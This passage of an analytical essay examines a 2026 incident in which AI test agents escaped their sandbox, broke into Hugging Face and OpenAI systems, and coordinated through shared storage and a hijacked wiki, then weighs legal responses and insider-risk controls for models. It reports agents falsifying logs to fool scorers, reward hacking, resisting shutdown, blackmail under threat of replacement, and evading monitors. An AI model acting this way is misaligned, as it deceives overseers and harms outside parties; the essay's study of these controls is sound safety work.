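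The rules are harder to apply from OpenAI's side. NIST's January category of uncompromised models roughly fits, because no human attacker had hijacked the agents. But many agents joined the attack after reading other agents' messages, and OpenAI lists those messages among the causes. This resembles prompt injection, except that another of OpenAI's own agents wrote the hostile text. If every agent that read such a message counted as compromised, very few uncompromised agents would be left to explain the incident. It makes more sense to treat the whole group as uncompromised, and NIST's October definition of a control incident allows this as long as the other agents don't count as adversaries.

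The EU code's rules on insider threats don't help Hugging Face, because they protect only a company's own models and infrastructure.

The code better fits a less famous part of the incident, in which OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI. This is a fairly clear case of insiders attacking the organisation that gave them access. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a group of servers in OpenAI's research environment and obtained credentials for several internal services. OpenAI says that these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

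Cybersecurity rules therefore gave Hugging Face good reason to keep intruders out and OpenAI good reason to protect itself, but they dealt much less with OpenAI's responsibility to protect Hugging Face. Insider-threat rules have always had this limit, because they mainly cover harm to the insider's own organisation.

### Misconduct by the agents, or a badly run test

Part of the explanation is that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope but carried on, and worked hard to falsify their records. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its transcripts had successfully disguised some of their actions, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the disguised actions METR noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that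 outputs had changed in the transcripts it received.

A security department would treat a person who doctored an activity log as acting in bad faith. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This distinction might matter under the deception clause of California's SB 53, because it isn't clear that a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

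The agents had learned some of this behaviour before the test began. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common over at least one run. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future.

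But OpenAI also ran the test badly. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had assumed the agents were isolated from one another, even though it gave them all the same credential for a service that didn't keep its users apart.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate and to move around the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the store. The responders fixed the immediate problem, but the leaders of incident response didn't realise how significant the communication between agents was.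 OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led it to respond earlier.

It had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes its statement that the models were running "with reduced cyber refusals". This explains why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they hacked a company outside the test.

Another safeguard missing from the test may have mattered more. In its products, OpenAI instructs its coding agents to stay within bounds, but the test ran without such instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the production setup, which includes them, cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If that result holds up, the agents were much easier to restrain than the story of a mass escape suggests, and the decision to leave out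 the instructions looks worse.

The two explanations support each other. A sandbox is needed because what's inside might try to leave, so evidence that the agents were inclined to leave makes the weak sandbox harder to excuse. The parties also have reasons to emphasise different parts of the story. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events, which makes the company look less careless. A state suing OpenAI needs to show that the company was at fault. METR had less at stake, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training, so its report naturally contains far more evidence about the agents than about the company.

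### California's suit

US state officials mostly blamed OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, describes how an agent escaped its test environment and spent days hacking Hugging Face. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach and blames a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The same language could be used about any company that had let an intruder in, but here the attack came from the company with the lax controls.

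California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a long-established category for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community, such as polluting a river. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but a breach of that law could still enter the case because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other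 statutes.

California's deception claim alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test environments and robust monitoring, then went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. The nuisance claim alleges that those tests endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

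The nuisance claim protects people outside the company, which insider-threat rules don't do. It also doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which state officials had decided the break-in did not meet. But courts will have to decide whether the way a software company tests its products can be a public nuisance.

California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

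Calling the model a threat actor need not excuse anyone, though Bonta's worry is reasonable, since a company might like to blame its model. A bank with no safeguards against dishonest clerks can't defend itself by pointing out that a clerk took the money. California makes a similar argument, alleging that OpenAI knew its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. The attack was foreseeable only if OpenAI should have expected that sort of behaviour, so the state is in effect accusing OpenAI of failing to treat its models as a threat.

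California also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the Hugging Face break-in was less unusual than OpenAI suggests, although the number doesn't measure how serious the other cases were. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in.

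### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They made about 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the report the company then submitted to the European Commission.

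The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent its report. Nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The EU code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage. The Next Web concludes that misaligned behaviour without a concrete consequence has no clear reporting deadline.

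That conclusion is largely right, though 18,000 unwanted posts are a loss of integrity for the wiki. Whether the incident counts as a breach may depend on whether the site let anyone post. If it did, the agents may not have bypassed any access control. They would instead have badly misused access that was open to everyone, which cybersecurity law doesn't describe very well.

### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

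By mid-October, the Commission had begun using its new enforcement powers. It had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin cites Euronews for this, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. According to Virkkunen, the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

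This question comes closer than anything in the US cases to a security rule that treats the model as the adversary, since an environment that a model can't break out of is a defence against the model. The EU code also recommends sandboxes, but to stop models copying their own weights rather than to stop them attacking third parties. The question is not yet a finding that anyone broke a rule.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the tests. The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's main model well, since it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

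Whether the exemption covers everything is less clear. The Act excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from it, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents within a laboratory.

The Commission has a better argument in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August report describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available. If it was already on sale when the tests ran, the exemption for activity before release doesn't obviously apply to the agents that used it. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested had fewer safeguards than the product. But Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their most capable models, and OpenAI says it runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It would be strange to treat a test as research exempt from a company's legal duties when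 the test helps the company meet those duties.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The requests also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, which could matter because Article 55 is about systemic risks to the EU.

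Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. On that theory, the companies would be at fault for not foreseeing what their models might do. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks explicitly covers models that escape human control, so the Commission wouldn't have to classify the model as an insider or an outsider.

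No regulator has yet publicly accused either company of breaching a cybersecurity duty that treats the model as the adversary. The most likely basis for such a case is the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, because the EU code counts AI models among insider threats. If the Commission used that duty against OpenAI, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems would be better evidence than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the duty covers only the provider's own infrastructure.

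## Applying insider-risk controls to models

Regulators are still working out which rules the July break-ins breached, but a company that uses AI models can protect itself without waiting for them. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes that companies manage their models with the controls they already use on powerful employees.

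### Nadella's argument

Engineers can trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines of code, but nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights in the same way. Companies are nevertheless giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take important actions. Nadella argues that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, so it can't rely on the supplier's assurances and should keep authority over the model.

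Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment". He treats models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. This is close to CERT's definition of an insider threat, which also covers unintentional harm.

Three of the four possible causes of the support company's leak are clearly mistakes or compromises: the mistyped address, the injected email and the planted backdoor. In the fourth, the agent sends 4,000 customer records to a data-cleaning service as part of its own plan. This fits either category less well, though Nadella could reasonably call the plan a mistake.

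The gap matters less because Nadella also tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. A hijacked model might do anything an attacker wants, so controls strong enough for that case should also restrain a model that pursues a harmful goal of its own. One exception is cutting off a model's outside connections. This defeats much of a hijacking, which often depends on sending stolen data out, but it doesn't stop an agent from sabotaging its own team's work.

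The controls must also be outside the model. Nadella traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A database account that can't export the customer database meets this requirement, but an instruction never to export it doesn't, because the model determines whether to follow the instruction.

Using a second model as a guard isn't enough by itself. Nadella favours having models test and check each other, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque model watching another, inside software that is also opaque.

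The essay closes with seven principles. A company should avoid depending on a single model for an important outcome, keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, test the whole system continuously, and set the model's permissions itself. It should also keep auditing independent of the model, be able to stop a model mid-task, and promptly tell those affected when something fails.

Microsoft sells identity and security software that such a system would need, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. That may help explain why Nadella emphasizes what surrounds the model so much, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

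### Microsoft's draft code and OpenAI's monitoring

Microsoft is also trying to improve the conduct of the models it builds. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which would require its AI to communicate in ways people can understand and never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Any violation would count as a failure, so an agent that resolved a complaint by exporting the customer database would fail even if the customer was satisfied.

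*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the code to train its models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the July break-in had made the discussion urgent.

The code fails Nadella's own test for a control because it works by changing the model. A model trained on it might still resist being shut down. The two documents still make sense together, because training can make misconduct rarer while outside controls limit the damage from the misconduct that remains.

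OpenAI gives the model's own character more weight. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. OpenAI still monitors its agents heavily, and has extended monitoring similar to its internal system to all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, so the two companies differ more in emphasis than in what they recommend.

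OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with four automated layers. The first uses probes that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. The second is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, the third is an agent that investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

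Monitoring might have changed what happened in July. OpenAI, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), said that if its current system for monitoring written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement about an attack it had already studied, so it is weaker evidence about the next one. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reports several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July.

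### Identity and least privilege

An employee logs in under their own name, so the company knows whose access to cancel and whom to question. Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model also needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). The technical side of this control is easy to apply to models. In July, OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package store, and separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which agents were leaving notes there.

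An agent's identity is harder to define than an employee's. A support agent may behave differently from one day to the next because the supplier has updated the model or someone has edited the agent's instructions. The company may also be running 200 copies of it. A useful identity record would therefore include the model version, instructions and tools, and each run would get its own credential.

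Even a perfect record of identity wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the agent that exported the 4,000 records used its own account in all four versions of the story. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) gives this as a reason traditional security controls aren't enough for agents, which can improvise while holding legitimate credentials.

Least privilege would have helped much more. A bank clerk who can open only her own customers' accounts can't steal everybody's data, and the same limit works on a model. In some ways it works better on a model, because employees dislike having to ask for access and some share passwords to avoid it. Software can give the support agent access to one customer's orders when the agent opens that customer's email, then withdraw it a minute later. The agent might still have leaked a record, but not 4,000. The limit also restricts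 what a confused deputy can do.

Neely points out that being brilliant doesn't get an analyst signing rights on a bank's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. In most AI deployments, according to Neely, a single click determines both what the model can do and what it is allowed to do.

Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Companies buy agents partly so that work can move between systems without waiting for a person, and some tasks need wide access. An agent that merges duplicate accounts has to compare many records. The company could let it read them all but block it from sending anything outside, which would have stopped this leak while barely affecting the task. An agent that also has to write to customers is harder to restrict, because it could leak data in the emails it is allowed to send.

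These controls assume that the agent can't break the software that enforces its permissions. Most employees couldn't do that. OpenAI's agents did it in July, so a company running a model with similar skills should treat its permission system as something the agent may attack.

### Logging and the problem of false alarms

Logs let an employer reconstruct what an employee did, and employees who know about the logs may behave better. A company can record more about a model, including every document the model read, every tool it used and often its written reasoning, whereas employers have no record of what an employee was thinking.

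That transcript may not be accurate. Nadella calls access to a model's written reasoning non-negotiable, but also says that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. There may also be less of it to read. According to the system card, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI told Axios that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The log of actions is more dependable, as long as software outside the agent writes it and the agent can't edit it.

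Someone also has to read the logs. Axios cites a researcher who analysed the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI. But when harmful actions are rare, even a small error rate in an automated monitor produces many false alarms.

Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over a million actions, we would expect it to flag about 10,000 harmless actions and about one harmful one.

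| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful action | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 999,999 harmless actions | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Only about one in 10,000 of the monitor's alarms is real, even though the monitor sounds excellent. At five minutes per alarm, checking the alarms from the million actions would take more than 800 hours, or nearly five months for one full-time employee. Anyone doing that job would soon start dismissing alarms without looking closely, including the real one.

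Using several layers of monitors can reduce false alarms, which is presumably one reason OpenAI does so. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks only what the first one flagged, about 100 false alarms remain, and a third monitor reduces that to about one. However, the extra layers slightly raise the chance of missing the harmful action, since all three monitors flag it only 97% of the time.

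These figures assume that the monitors err independently, and they probably don't. An unusual but legitimate export might look suspicious to all three. The figures also cover only a single harmful action, such as the support agent's export. An attack with hundreds of steps gives a monitor many more chances to catch it, and the July break-in lasted for days.

A company can also avoid some of the problem by using narrower rules. A support agent rarely has a harmless reason to send more than 50 customer records to a new address, so a rule that blocks this would produce few false alarms. It would also have stopped the leak instead of reporting it. The rule covers only a harm that somebody anticipated, so broad monitoring is still useful for other harms.

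### Separation of duties

Banks and accounts departments often require one person to request a large payment and another to approve it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a careless mistake goes through only if both people miss it. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 0.1% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent, both will approve one harmful request in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

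A company might try to get the same protection by having two AI agents review each export from its customer database. If both are copies of one model with the same flaw, whatever gets past the first will also get past the second. Both will still fail together in one case in a thousand, so the second review adds no protection.

Real reviewers share some failures but not all, and even a small overlap accounts for most of the cases in which both fail. Suppose that each reviewer fails once in 1,000 cases and that 10% of those failures come from a cause that affects both. The shared failures alone occur once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as both reviewers would fail if they were independent. Fixing either reviewer's other weaknesses would barely lower the rate at which both fail.

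Nadella's principle of model diversity is the obvious response, since models from different developers should share fewer flaws. They may still share some, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Two tired employees under pressure from the same manager may both approve a request they should have questioned.

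Separating duties is also meant to ensure that no one can act dishonestly without an accomplice. That protection is weaker among agents that can read each other's messages. Cheating spread from agent to agent in Vaid's experiments, and OpenAI's agents recruited each other for the July attack. The reviewing agent should therefore see the proposed export and the relevant policy, but preferably no arguments from the agent requesting it. A person should probably also approve any export of thousands of records.

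### Background checks and deterrence

Employers check an applicant's references, qualifications and criminal record because past conduct helps predict future conduct. A new model has no employment history, but developers can test it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they give it a task and watch what it does, much as one would test a person.

Developers can test a model in ways that employers can't test staff. They can put it through the same temptation thousands of times, change one detail and try again, and the results apply to every copy of the model.

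Models may behave better in tests than in use, however, just as applicants may behave better at interviews than at work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, blackmailed more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of being tested, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers this problem, and the company supplements its fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. A firm that only uses the model depends largely on the developer's tests, which probably didn't include the firm's customer database. It should also run its own tests and repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model.

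Of the insider-risk controls, deterrence carries over least well to models. Many employees could steal valuable data but don't, partly because they might lose their job or go to prison. A model has no salary or liberty to lose. It may respond to the prospect of replacement or retraining, but not necessarily by behaving better. Many models in the 2025 study turned to blackmail when they faced replacement, and Claude Opus 4.8 falsified far more labels when it had read that honest labels would lead to retraining. In July, agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts looked for ways to fool it.

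Training works by changing the model, not by making it fear punishment. But if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the misconduct. OpenAI's account of its monitoring covers how to watch agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

Deterrence still works on the people around the model. Neely recommends adding agents to the delegations register, a list some organisations keep of who can make which commitments on their behalf. A manager who has to sign for the support agent's access to the customer database has a good reason to limit it.

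### Shutdown

When a company suspects an employee of stealing data, it suspends their account and takes back their pass. The company can stop a model faster, and it doesn't have to give notice or risk an employment tribunal. Nadella compares this to an emergency brake that an authorised person can always pull, even during a task.

A brake is most useful when harm builds up slowly. The support agent's 4,000 records would have left in seconds, before anyone could react. Stopping one process may also leave the agent's other copies and scheduled jobs running. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A proper shutdown therefore has to cancel the agent's credentials, stop its other copies and remove what it left in shared storage.

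Employees rarely try to stop their employer from cancelling their account, since they have no way to do it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft's code addresses this by training models not to resist. That is worth doing, but shutting a model down should not require its cooperation. Cutting off its credentials and network connection works whether or not it has learned to accept shutdown, as long as it controls neither.

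A more ordinary obstacle is that the company may depend on the agent. A firm that no longer has enough support staff to answer its email will hesitate to stop the agent over a single alarm, particularly if most alarms are false. It would help to decide in advance who can stop the agent and who will do its work while it is stopped.

### What companies gain, and the objections

A company using these controls can act without proving intent. The security team can cut the agent off from the database before anyone knows whether it was tricked, confused or following an aim of its own. Suspicion also costs less than it would with people. An employer that openly assumed all its staff were compromised would soon lose them, but the same assumption about a model wrongs nobody if Microsoft's draft code is right that its AI is "not conscious". (Anthropic's constitution for Claude is less sure, and calls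 the company "deeply uncertain" about the model's moral status.)

But the company eventually has to decide whether to switch the agent back on, and then it needs to know why the model did what it did, because each cause needs a different fix. The security approach is valuable in an emergency because it lets the company postpone that question.

The measures are also familiar and easy to audit. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the support agent's account can export the database, whereas nobody has a comparable way to inspect a model's aims. But an audit often establishes only that a control exists. OpenAI's sandboxes would have satisfied many checklists in July, but agents still got out of them. Nadella's answer is to test the whole system continuously, including by attacking it. This is the right approach, but it requires testers who are about as good at finding weaknesses as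 the agents are, and their work will cost more than an audit.

Most large companies already have a security department with a budget, trained staff and the authority to block a risky system. These departments can start work on models straight away, without hiring alignment researchers, who are in short supply. The objection is that this shifts the burden from developers to customers. A developer may be able to correct a model's harmful tendency once for everybody, while thousands of customers who can't alter the model each have to build defences around it. A developer could also use its customers' controls as an excuse for releasing a worse model. Nadella is right that customers remain responsible whatever assurances a supplier gives, but the supplier should remain responsible too, even when customers have their own controls.

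Finally, the same controls cover attack, error and misalignment. Limiting the agent to one customer at a time would have prevented the loss of the 4,000 records, whichever of the three caused it. This is probably the best argument for the security approach, even though containment can't address harm that an agent does entirely within its permissions.

A control may not work equally well against all three. Accidents hit gaps in a company's defences only by chance, but an attacker looks for them, and a capable agent with a misaligned goal might too. A monitor that catches 99% of mistakes could catch a much smaller share of the actions that an agent has chosen because they look normal. Companies should therefore rely most on limits that don't depend on recognising bad behaviour, such as leaving the export function out of the support agent's account.

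## Harms and causes that a security approach leaves out

Blocking exports would have protected the 4,000 customer records, but it wouldn't stop a support agent from talking customers out of refunds they deserve, because the agent needs no extra access to do that. Security controls mainly defend against theft, sabotage and break-ins, and misalignment doesn't always involve any of these.

### Two fields with different habits

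Scholars usually distinguish AI safety from AI security by what needs protecting. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety as preventing harm that a system may do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. It classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and AI escaping human control as safety problems, and poisoned training data as a security problem. Under these definitions a misaligned model is a safety problem, so a company that treats its models as insider risks assigns a safety problem to its security department.

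The division is older than AI. Nuclear negotiators dealt with accidents and deliberate attacks separately, and separate laws developed for each. In AI, a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. But some security specialists count AI safety as part of their own field. Qi and colleagues worry that academics may ask for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security, and that officials who understand the term more narrowly may write rules that leave it out. Rules on "AI security" could likewise leave out misalignment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also treats safety and security as distinct disciplines, but recommends managing both under a single framework, with monitoring for accidents as well as intrusions and teams that include ethicists and social scientists.

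The two fields also estimate risk differently. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so safety engineers can usually measure how often each fault occurs and plan for the common ones. Past rates are a poor guide to attacks, so security engineers plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs by chance one time in a million may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

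A common complaint about calling models adversaries is that most of their failures are those of unreliable software. In the Princeton tests, for example, agents gave different results on identical tasks, but they were not looking for weaknesses in anyone's defences. A company that treats a model as an adversary may spend money on isolation that would do more good if spent on testing.

The complaint is valid for mistakes like the mistyped address, but not for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which found new weaknesses after OpenAI had fixed the first ones. Measured failure rates are also less trustworthy for models that recognise when they are being tested. So it makes sense to plan for the worst case with a skilled agent that has wide access, and to rely on ordinary error rates for an agent that can only look up one order at a time.

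### Harm without a breach

Suppose a company lets an agent choose its suppliers, and training has left the model with an unintended preference for one of them. The agent can favour that supplier in every order without exceeding its permissions. It leaks no secrets, changes no records and keeps the ordering system running. A research agent that quietly underperforms, or an assistant that slants the summaries it writes for a pension fund, also breaks no access rules.

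One reply is that the company has suffered an integrity failure, because the information it relies on is no longer sound. This use of the word has some precedent. Qi and colleagues count it as an integrity failure when an attacker crafts an input that makes a model err, even though nobody has altered a stored file. They also treat a model's guardrails as worth protecting whether or not breaking them does much harm. It seems arbitrary to count a wrong answer as an integrity failure when an attacker causes it but not when the model's own aim does.

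However, the attacker's victim can compare the wrong answer with the one the model gives to the untouched input. The purchasing agent has no untouched version to compare with, because the preference has been in the model since training. The statutory definition of integrity also concerns changing or destroying information, and a new recommendation does neither.

The broader meaning of integrity works well enough where there is a correct version to check against. False labels on transcripts, falsified logs and the training run that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made useless are all clearly integrity failures. The broader meaning works badly for advice, since two honest experts may disagree about which supplier is better.

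A company can sometimes detect a slant anyway. If two suppliers are equally good, an unbiased agent should choose each about half the time. Over 400 orders that means about 200 each, and chance alone would rarely shift the figure by more than 20. If 240 orders go to one supplier, something is probably wrong, even if the company could defend every order. This check is closer to how an auditor looks for discrimination in hiring than to how a security team uses access logs. It also requires many similar decisions and some idea of what a fair result would be, and a board has neither when it asks an agent for one report on whether to buy a competitor.

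Defining integrity broadly enough to cover all of this would also make the security department responsible for the quality of all the advice the company's software gives. It would be better to use the word only for cases that can be checked against a standard, and to have slanted advice reviewed by whoever would review a human adviser's work.

### Whose permission counts

Access is authorised when the system's owner allows it, which works when the owner is the one at risk. But suppose an insurer tells its claims agent to reject valid claims from people who seem unlikely to appeal. If the agent obeys, the policyholders lose money and the security team has nothing to investigate. If the agent refuses, the insurer loses a service it was counting on. If the agent sends the instruction to a regulator, it has leaked a confidential document, which an insider-threat programme should catch.

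The founder in Lynch and colleagues' experiments who hid a payment from investors was in much the same position as the insurer. GPT-5.5 warned the investors and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records, but from the founder's point of view only the warning was disloyal. Lynch and colleagues count both actions as misalignment, so their concept takes account of people outside the company, which insider-threat rules mostly don't do.

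California's SB 53 and many other laws give some protection to human employees who blow the whistle on such orders. No comparable law protects a model, and there are good reasons to be wary of such a law. An AI claims agent sees only part of the insurer's business and might report fraud that didn't happen, perhaps thousands of times. Open refusal is safer than secret reporting because it leaves the decision to people. But refusal will count as a fault under a security rule that measures only whether the agent followed orders.

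The law protects policyholders to some extent. Insurance regulation, data protection law and the AI Act's duty to manage risks to people's rights all apply even if the owner approved what the agent did. But these protections often depend on someone noticing the harm, and a policyholder who receives a polite rejection may not know the reason for it.

Developers also protect outsiders when they train a model to refuse certain orders. According to Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, intervening in the written principles behind this training, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, has the most effect on alignment. Frazier adds that US regulation of the content of these principles would face First Amendment obstacles. Companies that no policyholder or voter chose therefore largely decide which orders a model refuses. They represent outsiders poorly, but outsiders may have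 no other representation when an order reaches the agent.

Governments can also speak for the public, and the word "security" may affect which harms they look for. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which the country's technology department called a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these begin with a person who means harm, so an insurer's AI agent that handles claims unfairly would not obviously belong on the list.

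The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks military and national security uses of AI carry their own security risks. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cites the safety institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards such uses.

The institute seems to have kept misalignment in its remit after the change of name. A ministerial statement from the same month, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), accepts that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute has since studied cheating and scheming by models. But a security body has less reason to study models that follow instructions and still treat the public badly.

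### Containment and the model's aims

Putting an agent in a good sandbox does not change its aims. If the sandbox works, the agent's owner may never learn that anything is wrong, and the supplier will go on selling the same model to customers with weaker defences.

Containment may also get harder as models improve. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100. Harm then occurs in one task out of 100,000. If a more capable successor has the same aims but can get past the sandbox one time in five, harm occurs in one task out of 5,000, which is twenty times as often. Without a better sandbox, returning to the old rate would require changing the model so that it makes harmful attempts one-twentieth as often.

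Defenders of containment can reply that nobody yet knows how to verify a model's aims, because tests and the model's written reasoning give only partial evidence. A company that waited for proof of good aims would wait indefinitely. If it relied on training alone, it couldn't measure well how often the model would still attempt harm, so it needs outside limits in either case.

This reply succeeds as an argument for several layers of defence. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that training models to be harmless should not be dismissed just because determined users could get round it, since it did reduce accidental harm. A sandbox is also worth having, even though it does not change the model's aims.

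However, the layers may fail together, because a model skilled enough to behave well only when watched is probably also good at finding holes in a sandbox. A board may also pay for a sandbox that satisfies its auditors and consider the problem solved. Containment gives alignment research more time, but that time is wasted if nobody funds the research.

### When the developer becomes the threat

Security law can also shift attention from the model to its maker, as happened with Anthropic in 2026. The Department of War had asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic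 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told judges in May that the government typically reserves this label for companies from adversary countries.

The department relied on two laws with slightly different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
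|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct, besides sabotage and malicious functions | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September |

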